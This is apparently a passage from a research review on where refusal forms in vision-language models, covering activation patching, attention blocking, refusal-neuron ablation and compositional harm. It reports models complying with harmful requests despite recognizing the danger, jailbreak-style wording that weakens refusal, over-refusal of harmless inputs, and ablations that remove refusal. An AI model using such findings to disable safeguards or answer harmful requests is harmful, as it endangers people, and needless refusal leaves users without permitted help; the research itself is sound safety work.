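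Copying states from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether the refusal depends on the states they replace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that this isn't symmetrical with copying in the other direction. For example, if the image tokens and the query tokens can each trigger the refusal, copying either group's states into the harmless run may cause a refusal, but replacing only one group's states in the harmful run may not prevent it.

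A successful patch may transfer information about the image rather than a decision to refuse. Image tokens that come before the question can't contain a judgement about the request, so patching them can only transfer what the picture shows, such as the price tag. The query tokens could contain either information about the price tag or a judgement based on it. One way to test which of these matters at the final position is to replace the state there with the one from a refusal on a different subject, such as a question about a weapon. If the model then refuses to help with the bicycle, information about price tags can't be the reason.

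A noise image could test whether the query tokens are sufficient for refusal, but the result could be misleading. Even a blank image changes how often some models refuse. A model given noise may also apologize because it can't identify anything in the image, and the refusal score would count that apology as a refusal.

### The closest existing experiment

No published study appears to have used this design with refusal as the outcome in a vision-language model. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) come closest in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*. They made 60 pairs of pictures, each pair sharing one question, such as "Can I swim here now?" or "Can I serve these to someone with a peanut allergy?" The pictures and questions are harmless alone, but one picture in each pair makes the combination unsafe. They also made 57 pairs in which the picture stays the same and one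 word changes, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing.

The researchers told three models to judge each combination and reply "Yes" if it was safe and "No" if it wasn't. They then copied states between the safe and unsafe runs and measured how far the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", moved towards its value in the other run. For the picture pairs, they copied the states at the final position, the most important word in the question, and the image tokens covering the edited area.

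Patching the edited area worked only in the earlier layers. Patching the final position did little at first, then became effective within a few layers. Patching the important word had little effect on average. The table shows the first layer, counting from 0, in which copying the final position's state from the safe run into the unsafe run restored more than half the difference.

| Model | Layers | Picture pairs used | First layer above half | Restoration one layer earlier | Restoration at that layer |
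|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 25 | 44 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 15 | 18 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 25 | 26 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The pairs that differed in one word gave almost the same layers (45, 19 and 26). The final position began to control the verdict at about the same depth whether the evidence came from the picture or the question. The two sets used different instructions and pictures, so small differences between their results mean little.

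For pictures, the effect of patching the edited area fades at earlier layers than those where patching the final position works well. In the layers between, the information that separates safe from unsafe must be somewhere the researchers didn't patch, or be spread over several positions. It could be in the other words of the question, the formatting markers or the rest of the image tokens. This is what we would expect from the text-mediated pathway, but patching one word can't confirm it. Patching all the query tokens together, as Salazar and colleagues did, would be a better test.

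The final position evidently holds the model's own classification of an input, even when it is wrong. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues scored every input, including those the models got wrong, using the average difference between safe and unsafe states at that position. They measured how often an input from one group scored higher than an input from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the layers in the table, the scores almost perfectly separated pictures the models classified as safe from those they classified as unsafe, at 0.94 to 0.995. They separated pictures that were actually safe from those that were actually unsafe less well, levelling off at 0.75 to 0.82.

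A safety verdict is still different from a refusal, because a model that calls a request unsafe when instructed to classify it might answer the same request when a user asks. The yes-or-no format could also affect the route, as the list of permitted answers did in recognition. These results suggest where to look for a refusal decision, but a refusal might form in other layers or take another route.

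### Finding pairs that differ only in harm

Patching transfers every difference between two pictures, including those unrelated to harm. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right and changes little else, but no comparable operation turns a harmless picture into a harmful one. Researchers have to edit pictures instead, and editing software often changes too much or too little.

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, used an image-editing model to remove whatever made a picture unsafe, such as a weapon or blood. An automated check rejected 72% of the edits and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, leaving about one in five. Repeated attempts still produced 1,510 pairs. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues had a similar problem, with some pixels differing outside the intended area in 46 of their 60 picture pairs. Even an edit that changes only the intended area can affect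 other image tokens through the vision encoder.

Small visual differences can have large effects on refusal. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem in which a red circle drawn on a picture led to refusal in 73.1% of cases, while a white circle in the same place led to refusal in 41.8%. If the price tag in the bicycle photograph were red and the ribbon white, the patch might transfer a response to the colour. To check for this, researchers can patch between two images with an equally large but harmless difference, such as a red ribbon and a white one. If that also changes the refusal score, the effect isn't specific to harm.

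The model must also respond differently to the two pictures, which rules out many pairs. InternVL3-8B judged only 15 of the 60 picture pairs correctly. In the tests by Helbling and colleagues, the most common mistake on a pair was to judge both pictures safe. When Li and colleagues asked models how to do what a harmful picture showed, the refusal rate ranged from about 10% to 93% across models, so some models would also provide few pairs that differ in refusal. The remaining pairs are those the model handles as intended, and in these pairs recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are hardest to tell apart.

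### Refusals longer than one word

The first-token refusal score works well only if a model's refusals and answers begin differently. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) checked this for Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken requests. All 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 answers began with "I", so the first token is a good sign of what follows in that setting. A vision-language model may be harder to score, because "I" can also begin a description or an abstention.

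Researchers could fix the opening words of the reply and measure a later choice. Salazar and colleagues similarly started the model's replies to ordinary questions with words such as "The dog is located at the", measured the next word, and found the same pathways as before. For refusal, a researcher could start both replies with "I" and compare the probabilities of "cannot" and "can". Starting with "I cannot" and comparing "help" with "see" would help distinguish a safety refusal from an abstention. But the model might never have produced those opening words on its own, so the researcher should also have it generate complete replies after each patch.

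### Scores near 0 or 1

The restoration score divides by the difference between two runs' refusal scores, so it becomes unreliable when that difference is small. If the refusal score is 0.97 with the price tag and 0.95 with the ribbon, a random change of 0.01 produces a restoration score of 0.5. Researchers can avoid this by requiring a minimum difference.

Large differences create another problem. Probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1 and quickly in the middle, so a patch can have a substantial effect that barely shows. The log-odds, $\ln\bigl(S/(1-S)\bigr)$, don't flatten out in this way. Suppose the refusal score is 0.01 with the ribbon and 0.99 with the price tag, which correspond to log-odds of about −4.6 and 4.6. A patch that moves the log-odds a quarter of the way, to −2.3, raises the refusal score only to 0.09. The restoration score is then

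$$\frac{0.09 - 0.01}{0.99 - 0.01} \approx 0.08$$

If three other groups of tokens contributed equally, patching each one separately would give 0.08, and the researcher might conclude that none of them mattered.

The choice of measure has changed results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, as it recalled facts. Measuring probability, rather than the difference between two raw scores, made the last token of the subject's name look more important relative to other positions. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the difference in raw scores between a correct and an incorrect answer to trace visual information in four model families.

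Another option is to count how often a patch changes the model's most likely answer, as in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026). That study showed models pictures such as a blue strawberry, with one prompt about the visible colour and another about the usual colour, and patched the final position in both directions. Counting changed answers requires no division and would be easy to interpret for refusal. But the count would not reflect a patch that moved the refusal score from 0.01 to 0.45, so it works best alongside the log-odds.

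## What complex inputs do to information flow and refusal

Causal patching works best with simple inputs, such as a drawing of one shape and a question with a one-word answer. Real photographs and conversations are more complex, which can change the route visual information takes and how often a model refuses. "Complexity" can mean several things, and the table separates six of them, using the photograph of the locked bicycle.

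| Kind of complexity | Example | What changes for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded scene | The rack holds thirty bicycles | It has to find the right bicycle first |
| Degraded image | The photograph is dark and blurred | The image tokens carry less information about the lock |
| Text inside the image | A note on the frame names the owner | It has to read words from image tokens |
| Combined meaning | A shop's price tag hangs from the handlebars | The picture and the question are each harmless alone |
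| Follow-up question | The user asks about the lock's brand first | The earlier reply may lack what the new question needs |
| Step-by-step answer | The model describes the scene before it replies | Its own words become another source of information |

Crowded images can change how information flows through the model. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B located a single drawn shape directly from the image tokens, but relied on the query tokens to locate objects in photographs. Added complexity does not always reduce refusal. Li and colleagues found that models refused more often when an image contained a written harmful request than when it only pictured the subject.

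### Direct and step-by-step answers

A model that reasons before answering needs the image for longer. The main evidence comes from *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, which asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count the shapes of one colour in drawings of six or seven coloured shapes. The model either gave only the answer or first reasoned step by step in at most 120 words. The researchers blocked attention to the image tokens at different points.

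For direct answers, the model needed the image only while it processed the question. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image lowered accuracy if the block began before about layer 44 of 64. Blocking attention to the image from the formatting markers before the answer, or from the answer's own tokens, did not lower accuracy at any layer. The pattern was the same for counting objects in photographs, except that the block on the question's tokens had to begin before about layer 24 to lower accuracy.

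Kim and colleagues found almost the reverse in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where visual information went to the markers and hardly any went to the question. The tasks may explain the difference. They asked for the main object in a picture, while counting shapes by colour requires the model to match the question against several objects.

Step-by-step answers were less accurate when the model couldn't attend to the image while writing them, even if the question's tokens could. Blocking the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 points in one run on 50 drawings and by 28 points in another. The loss was about a third smaller if the model could write 32 tokens before the image was blocked, and small if it could write 64.

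To check whether the instruction to reason caused the loss, the researchers kept it but made the reply begin with "Answer:", and the loss disappeared. The loss must therefore come from writing the longer reply, and the cause could be the reasoning or just the extra tokens written without the image. Reasoning didn't improve accuracy on the photographs, and when the researchers then blocked the image, accuracy fell below that of direct answers.

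### Putting the picture's content into words

The same researchers gave the model written descriptions of the drawings. A list of every shape's colour, type and position, without the count, removed the loss completely. A list that left out the colours didn't, and neither did unrelated text of the same length. The model didn't need the image when the text contained the information needed to answer the question.

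The next test used follow-up questions. The model might first have to name the quarter of a drawing that contained the only red triangle, and then count the blue objects in that quarter. If the first reply only named the correct quarter, the model still needed the image for the second question. If the reply also listed the colours and shapes there, blocking the image had almost no effect. When a reply of the same length listed only the shapes, the model again needed the image. InternVL3-14B showed the same pattern, but written descriptions affected its follow-up answers less.

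The model can also supply the missing information itself. In step-by-step answers to the follow-up questions, the score fell by 16.7 points when the image was blocked just before the model first wrote a colour it needed. The score did not fall when the image was blocked after the model had written enough to determine the count. The model may no longer have needed the image because it had written the colours, but this block also came later, when the model may already have computed the count.

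These results suggest that when a model reasons about a harmful picture, its refusal could depend on how it has described the picture. Li and colleagues' refusal rates are consistent with this. With a neutral question and a harmful picture, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused far less often than the ordinary version, but the gap was much smaller when the image contained the request in writing. The reasoning version may have described the pictures in harmless terms and then based its answers on those descriptions. Nobody seems to have tested this by adding the missing detail to the model's reasoning, and the difference could have other causes.

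### Replacing the picture partway through an answer

To check that these losses didn't just come from general disruption, the researchers replaced the image instead of blocking it. They made a second version of each drawing with some shapes recoloured so that the correct count changed. Partway through an answer about the original, they replaced the keys and values at the image positions in every layer with those from the second version. The question and the words already written kept their original keys and values.

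The substitution moved the model's answers towards the count in the second drawing only if it came before the model had written the relevant colours. General disruption can't easily explain a shift towards one particular number. Recolouring a shape in a different quarter lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 4.6), and substituting the original drawing's own keys and values left the reply unchanged. The experiment covered only follow-up questions about synthetic drawings, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

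The opening words of an answer don't fully determine how much the rest depends on the image. The researchers took the first 64 tokens of an answer and made the model process them again, either allowing or blocking attention from the follow-up question to the image. They then blocked access to the image from token 65 onwards and let the model finish. They tested both openings originally generated with the question able to access the image and openings generated without that access.

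| Source of the first 64 tokens | Question could attend to the image in the replay | Accuracy without later cut (%) | Accuracy with later cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with access | Yes | 87 | 81 |
| Run with access | No | 80 | 66 |
| Run without access | Yes | 83 | 67 |
| Run without access | No | 69 | 33 |

When the opening words were identical, the cut did more damage if the question had been unable to attend to the image. The internal states must therefore have carried visual information that the words didn't express. The experiment can't show whether the question's states, the opening words' states or both carried it, because the replay recalculated both sets. In InternVL3-14B, the effect of earlier access appeared only at the start of ordinary answers, and the researchers didn't establish the replay result for that model.

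A similar replacement could test refusal. Suppose a model starts its reply about the bicycle by describing the scene, and a researcher replaces the price tag with a ribbon before the model mentions the tag. If the refusal disappears, it still depended on the picture. If the replacement has no effect after the model has written "price tag", the refusal may depend on the written description, or it may already have been decided.

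### Measuring information flow in long answers

Most knockout studies measure one word, but captions and step-by-step answers can run to a hundred or more. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, adapted the method to these. They multiplied the probabilities of all $L$ tokens in the original answer, with and without a cut, and took the $L$th root of each product:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\hat{p}^{\,1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} \times 100\%$$

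$p$ is the probability of the whole answer in an untouched run, and $\hat{p}$ is its probability after the cut. Without the root, small effects on each token would look large. For example, if a cut lowers every token's probability by 5% in a 125-token answer, the whole answer becomes 99.84% less likely, but the change measured with the root is −5%.

The researchers blocked attention across nine layers at a time in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the cross-attention model Llama 3.2 11B Vision, using only examples the models answered correctly. All three models depended heavily on attention from text to image in the early or middle layers. When they had to read words in photographs, this dependence was stronger than in the other tasks, and the final position also drew directly on the image in later layers. Captioning also involved substantial direct flow from the image to the final position.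 This may be because both tasks need details that the query tokens don't retain.

In the third task, the models reasoned in writing to answer questions about charts. The researchers first measured how much the entire response needed attention from text to image, then supplied the finished reasoning and measured only the short final answer. With the reasoning supplied, Llama and Qwen needed hardly any of this attention, while LLaVA still needed some. These results, from real charts and different models, support the result from the coloured shapes.

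Some words depended on the image much more than others. In Llama's chart answers, blocking attention from text to image lowered the probability of "examine" by 77% and of "the" by 7%. Words for visible things did not always depend on the image. In LLaVA's captions, the probability of "food" fell by only 1%, because the word usually came in a stock phrase such as "a plate of food".

Refusals also contain stock phrases. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", the words that follow may depend little on the picture, even if the picture caused the refusal. An average over the whole reply could therefore hide the picture's effect. If one token in 125 loses 90% of its probability and the others don't change, the formula gives only −1.8%. Researchers studying refusal would do better to measure the token at which refusing and answering diverge.

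### Degraded images and abstention

A model should decline to classify images more often when they are blurred or noisy. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested this with 1,000 photographs of animals, vehicles and other familiar objects, corrupted with noise, blur or pixelation. They told models such as Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini to classify each picture, with or without an instruction to reply "unknown" if they couldn't do so confidently.

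With that instruction, the models rejected more pictures as the corruption increased and classified the rest much more accurately. Some models rejected very noisy pictures even without it. All these rejections are abstentions rather than safety refusals.

The study also measured uncertainty without access to the models' internal states. The researchers had a model describe each picture 20 times with some randomness, converted each caption $i$ into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and calculated how much the captions differed:

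$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of captions. If all the captions mean the same thing, the diversity is 0. Diversity increased with corruption and was higher for pictures that a model rejected.

This worked less well in specialist subjects. On galaxy photographs, accuracy fell as human annotators disagreed more about what a picture showed, but caption diversity stayed flat and the option to reject hardly helped. On heart traces, GPT-4o mini instead rejected too much. It rejected all 500 random line drawings, but its precision was only 0.36, which means it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 genuine traces.

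In rare cases, distorting a harmless image triggers a safety system. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) reports eight cases in which Google's Gemini Pro Vision declined such images for conflicting with its safety settings, probably because it mistook them for explicit content. The block may have come from a filter around the model.

Blur could therefore increase one kind of refusal and decrease another. If a photograph is too blurred to show the price tag, a model might stop refusing for safety reasons but start responding that the lock is unclear. The total number of refusals could stay the same even though the reasons had changed.

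### Harm that arises only in combination

A photograph of a rooftop and the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each harmless, but together they suggest that someone may be considering suicide. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) give this example in *VLSU*. They collected 8,187 pairs of real pictures and written queries, and had people rate the picture, the query and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, as in a history lesson.

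The researchers had 17 models assign the same ratings. Accuracy was about 90% when the picture, the query and the combination were all unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% in the five models they compared in detail. Random guessing among three ratings would give 33%.

In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had rated both parts correctly when it saw them separately. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that these errors come from a failure to combine the parts, not from the vision encoder. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can correctly rate the rooftop photograph as safe without detecting how high the roof is, and the height makes the combination worrying. Asking the models to describe the relevant detail would test the vision encoder better than asking for a safety rating.

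Prompting models to assess the picture, the query and then the two together helped some of them. It raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8 to 54.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 42.3 to 51.4, so these two models could evidently use more of the available information than they normally did. The scores of three higher-scoring models changed by a point or less, and the best result, 65.3, was far below the human score of 91.

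The study measured refusal in only two models, under one instruction that stressed harmlessness and another that stressed helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of each type of combination that the models refused.

| Model | Instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Harmless | 34.7 | 62.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Helpful | 4.6 | 10.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Harmless | 12.9 | 23.4 | 71.2 |
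| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Helpful | 22.7 | 30.7 | 57.5 |

The pictures and queries were the same under both instructions, so Gemini's refusal rate can't have changed because the harm was harder to see. The helpful instruction lowered Gemini's log-odds of refusal by roughly similar amounts for safe (2.4), borderline (2.7) and unsafe (2.1) combinations. Qwen instead refused fewer unsafe combinations and more safe ones, so its refusals distinguished less well between them.

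### When signs of refusal appear

If a model has to combine a picture with a question before it can recognize harm, the recognition may come in a later layer. *HiddenDetect* tested this with a refusal vector. This differs from a refusal direction, which comes from comparing hidden states. The researchers listed words that often appeared when models refused harmful requests about pictures, and added related words that ranked among the top five vocabulary scores in any layer. The refusal vector $r$ has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the 20 tokens on the final list and 0 for all others. The score for layer $\ell$ is the cosine similarity

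$$F_\ell = \frac{z_\ell \cdot r}{\lVert z_\ell \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

where $z_\ell$ holds the vocabulary scores that the output matrix gives for the final position's hidden state after that layer.

Plainly worded harmful requests scored high across the layers, with or without a matching picture. Requests worded to get around safety training scored lower in the early and middle layers and peaked later, and those with generated pictures peaked later still. The researchers report a strong correlation between a late peak and the model complying, but show it only in a plot, without a coefficient. They attribute the delay to the extra processing needed to integrate the picture with the text.

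Their comparison complicates this explanation. Adding a matching picture didn't noticeably weaken the score of a plainly worded request, so processing a picture isn't enough to suppress the signal. The indirect wording seems to matter more. The signal was both weaker and later, and either difference could explain why the model complied.

It is also unclear whether the score measures refusal. The list contains "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "criminal", "dangerous", "illegal" and "deadly". A model that has recognized a dangerous subject could score highly without being more likely to refuse.

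Increasing the weights in layers 16 to 29 of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B by 10% raised the number of harmless requests the model rejected from 33 to 47, on a set with alarming words and harmless pictures. This is some causal evidence that these layers can affect refusal. But the researchers report no comparison with other layers, and strengthening layers doesn't test whether the timing of the signal matters.

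### Three explanations for weaker refusal

When a model answers a complex harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, detected it too late to affect the reply, or detected it in time and answered anyway. These failures need different remedies, because training a model to detect harm won't help if it already does so in time.

The first explanation has the most direct support when harm arises only in combination. The VLSU models often missed such harm even when asked outright for a safety rating, which should have made it easier to notice. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. In the layers it associates with refusal, harmful words received an average of 16.2% of the attention paid to text, while visual signs of risk received too little attention. This evidence is weaker because it rests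 on attention weights alone.

The late-recognition explanation has the least support. *HiddenDetect* found a correlation, but nobody appears to have shown that making the same signal appear earlier restores refusal.

There are clearer signs that models can recognize harm without acting on it. Wei and colleagues found safety warnings in many of LLaVA's harmful replies. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that recognition and refusal can be separate within a text-only model. Harmful and harmless requests were most distinct around layer 9. The change in hidden states that accompanied refusal grew much larger in late layers and was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. *When Safety Overrides Vision* similarly concludes that models often abstain even when they have encoded the visual evidence. These findings don't show how often a vision-language model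 recognizes harm but fails to act on it.

The table shows how the explanations' predictions differ for a complex request that the model answers and a simple version of it that the model refuses.

| Measurement on the complex request | Harm not recognized | Harm recognized too late | Harm recognized but not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a harm probe in each layer | Near chance throughout | High only in late layers | High as early as for the simple request |
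| Effect of adding the simple request's harm signal in a middle layer | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Little change |
| Mention of the danger in the reply | Rare | More likely after the answer has begun | Common |

The second test would have to transfer only the difference between harmful and harmless states, because copying the whole state could also transfer a decision to refuse. The model might then refuse under any of the three explanations.

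*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) has a practical way to make the third measurement, using an automated judge to decide separately whether a reply shows awareness of the specific danger and whether it refuses. A reply that does both is a genuine refusal, and one that shows awareness but helps anyway is informed compliance. A refusal without awareness is a blind refusal, and a reply that does neither is a deflection. Counting blind refusals is useful because a model that can barely understand pictures might otherwise look safe. But a model can recognize a danger without mentioning it, so the judge can't replace internal measurements.

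### Length, content and task

Attack research from July 2026 also reports that refusal falls as inputs grow more complex. Researchers have to rule out other differences between the inputs before attributing the fall to complexity, such as length, since complex inputs are usually longer. Zhang and colleagues controlled for length by comparing images with filler text of about the same number of tokens, and the same control would work for crowded scenes and long conversations.

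Content is harder to hold constant. In VLSU, the image-query pairs that were harmful only in combination used different pictures and queries from the plainly unsafe pairs, so their harm may also have been milder or less certain. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made a closer comparison by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash moral dilemmas as text, captions or images. In one set, the model refused 1.06% of the text versions, 1.03% of the captions and 0.51% of the images. The lower rate for images fits the idea that pictures weaken refusal, but the model refused so rarely in every format that the result is weak evidence about harmful requests.

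The type of task can affect refusal even when the harm is the same. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* found that every model it tested refused less often when asked to locate something in a picture than when asked a question about it. Models answer location requests with coordinates, and they may have seen few refusals of such requests in training. If a study makes its inputs more complex by asking the model to point, count or fill in a list, refusal could fall because of the new task rather than the added complexity.

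Researchers can check whether complexity specifically weakens the response to harm by making harmless requests more complex in the same way. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 90% to 70% for harmful requests and from 20% to 6% for harmless ones. The log-odds of refusal fall by about 1.4 in both groups, although the drop in percentage points is larger for harmful requests. The model would have become less likely to refuse in general, with no sign that it had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

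## Switching off neurons, attention heads and layers

To find out whether refusal depends on a component, researchers can switch the component off and count the refusals that remain. This technique, ablation, works on single neurons, attention heads and whole layers. Li and colleagues applied it to neurons in ten vision-language models and found dozens per model that affect refusal of written requests, but very few that affect refusal of harmful pictures. Studies of heads and layers place the important components at different depths, partly because they switch them off in different ways.

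### Replacing a neuron's activity

In this study, a neuron is one entry in a vector that a layer computes to update the hidden state. Most neurons are in the feed-forward units, which expand the hidden state into two longer vectors (the gate branch and the up branch), multiply them entry by entry, and compress the result. The entries of the attention units' outputs also count as neurons.

Setting a neuron to zero may give it a value it never normally takes. Suppose a neuron averages 8 on harmful requests and 5 on harmless ones. Zero is typical of neither, so any change in the reply could come from the abnormal value. Li and colleagues instead gave each neuron $n$ its average activation over a set of safe requests $D$:

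$$\hat{a}_n = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a_n(x)$$

In the example, the neuron moves from 8 to 5, its usual level for harmless requests. The model then processes a harmful request with only that neuron changed.

Zeroing can mislead, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows. In Pythia-160M, a small text-only model, zeroing a head in the last layer sometimes raised the score of the correct next word, even though the head's own output supported that word. This happened because a normalization step before the output divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing the head's output made the state smaller, so the model divided it by a smaller number and the rest of the state had a larger effect on the output.

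### The test for a single neuron

Li and colleagues' probes had shortlisted about 2,000 neurons per model. In each round of the search, the researchers tested up to 500 of them, one at a time. They set the neuron to its safe average on 250 harmful requests and measured how far the first-token refusal score fell. Disturbing almost any neuron might change this score a little, so they did the same with 300 control neurons from outside the shortlist, spread over the layers in similar proportions. The test statistic is

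$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the neuron's average effect, and $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the control neurons' effects. If the controls lower the score by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, a neuron that lowers it by 0.007 has a $Z$ of 3.

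At the usual 5% threshold, 500 tests would let through about 25 neurons by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the accepted neurons. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{500}$$

The threshold depends on how many neurons have strong effects. If 76 neurons pass, the weakest can have a p-value of up to 0.0076 (a $Z$ of about 2.4). If only one passes, it needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less (a $Z$ of about 3.7 or more). The correction is stricter when few neurons pass, as in the search for visual neurons. It couldn't reduce 76 strong neurons to one, but it could exclude a few with moderate effects.

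The control neurons have a weakness too. Li and colleagues shortlisted neurons whose activity differs between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so using the safe average probably changes their activity more than that of the controls. Some may have passed the test because of this larger change, even if refusal is no more sensitive to them than to other neurons. A stricter control would change the activity of unrelated neurons by the same amount.

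### Self-repair and repeated searches

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported self-repair in text-only models, where ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda measured it for single heads. They call the amount that a head's own output adds to the score of the correct next word its direct effect, and define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

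where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the word's raw score after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has replaced 0.3 of the missing 0.5.

Across several model families, the compensation was usually partial, but it varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of it. These results concern next-word prediction in text-only models, so they don't show how much compensation to expect in refusal.

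To find possible backups, Li and colleagues searched each model three times. Before each new search, they held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and retrained the probes on the altered model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds. Across the models, they found between 38% and 78% of the final total in the first round. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, they found more neurons in the second round than in the first.

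Li and colleagues treat the neurons found in later rounds as backups that self-repair had hidden. Some may be, but the researchers may have missed others earlier because they tested only the top 500 candidates. Removing the confirmed neurons and retraining the probes brings new candidates into the top 500, so a neuron found in the second round might have had the same effect in the first. To identify a backup, they would have to measure a neuron's effect before and after switching off the first group and show that it had grown. They don't report that comparison.

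### Text neurons and visual neurons

The search for text neurons used 900 harmful written requests and 900 harmless ones. The search for visual neurons used VISAFE-DETECT, a collection of 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe pictures, each paired with the same neutral question about how to perform the activity shown. The visual search also covered one more type of component than the text search.

The researchers then tested a model on VISAFE-EVAL with all its text neurons switched off, and again with all its visual neurons switched off instead. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o. Results for harmful requests are averaged over the eight image conditions.

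| Model | Text / visual neurons found | Harmful request, text neurons off | Harmful request, visual neurons off | Neutral question and harmful picture, text neurons off | Neutral question and harmful picture, visual neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
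| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | −27.0 | +0.6 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | −40.0 | −1.4 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | −43.1 | +0.6 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | −48.9 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | −26.7 | n/a | −26.4 | n/a |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | −65.0 | n/a | +0.2 | n/a |

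On harmful requests, switching off the text neurons lowers refusal by an average of 43 points, while switching off the visual neurons changes it by about 1. When the harm is only in the picture and the model is asked the neutral question, switching off the text neurons still lowers refusal by 20 points on average. The one model with no fall, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, refused only about 10% of these inputs to begin with. Most of the models therefore seem to refuse written and pictured harm partly through the same neurons. Other components must also contribute, since Qwen3-VL-8B still refuses about 75% of the harmful pictures with its text neurons off.

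In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one ablation changes 105 neurons and the other changes only one, so it is unsurprising that the first has a larger effect. The search found no small group of visual neurons comparable to the text neurons, but the models may spread the same function over many neurons with small individual effects. Li and colleagues also make this distinction, describing visual safety as "diffuse", which they say doesn't mean absent.

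They also don't report switching off an equally large group of random neurons, so the fall in refusal could in principle reflect general damage. Their other tests make this unlikely. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 7.4% when the text neurons were off. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models they tested. Scores on MMMU, a test of questions about pictures, also changed little, but the models had scored only 20% to 31% beforehand, which left little room to detect a loss.

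The size of the effect depends on the requests. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off the text neurons lowers refusal by 21 points on held-out requests from the collections used in the search, by 16.5 points on Do-Not-Answer, a separate set, and by 72 points on VISAFE-EVAL. VISAFE-EVAL contains requests that most of the models normally refuse. A third of the harmful requests used in the search and 102 of the 472 requests in VISAFE-EVAL come from HarmBench, so the two sets may overlap, but 102 requests are too few to explain a 72-point fall.

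### Effects that don't transfer

Switching off visual neurons can greatly lower refusal on pictures like those used in the search. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off the single visual neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out pictures from VISAFE-DETECT but had no overall effect on VISAFE-EVAL. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, switching off eight neurons lowered refusal by 40 points on VISAFE-DETECT and 1.9 points on VISAFE-EVAL. The largest effect on VISAFE-EVAL was 6.3 points, in InternVL3.5-14B.

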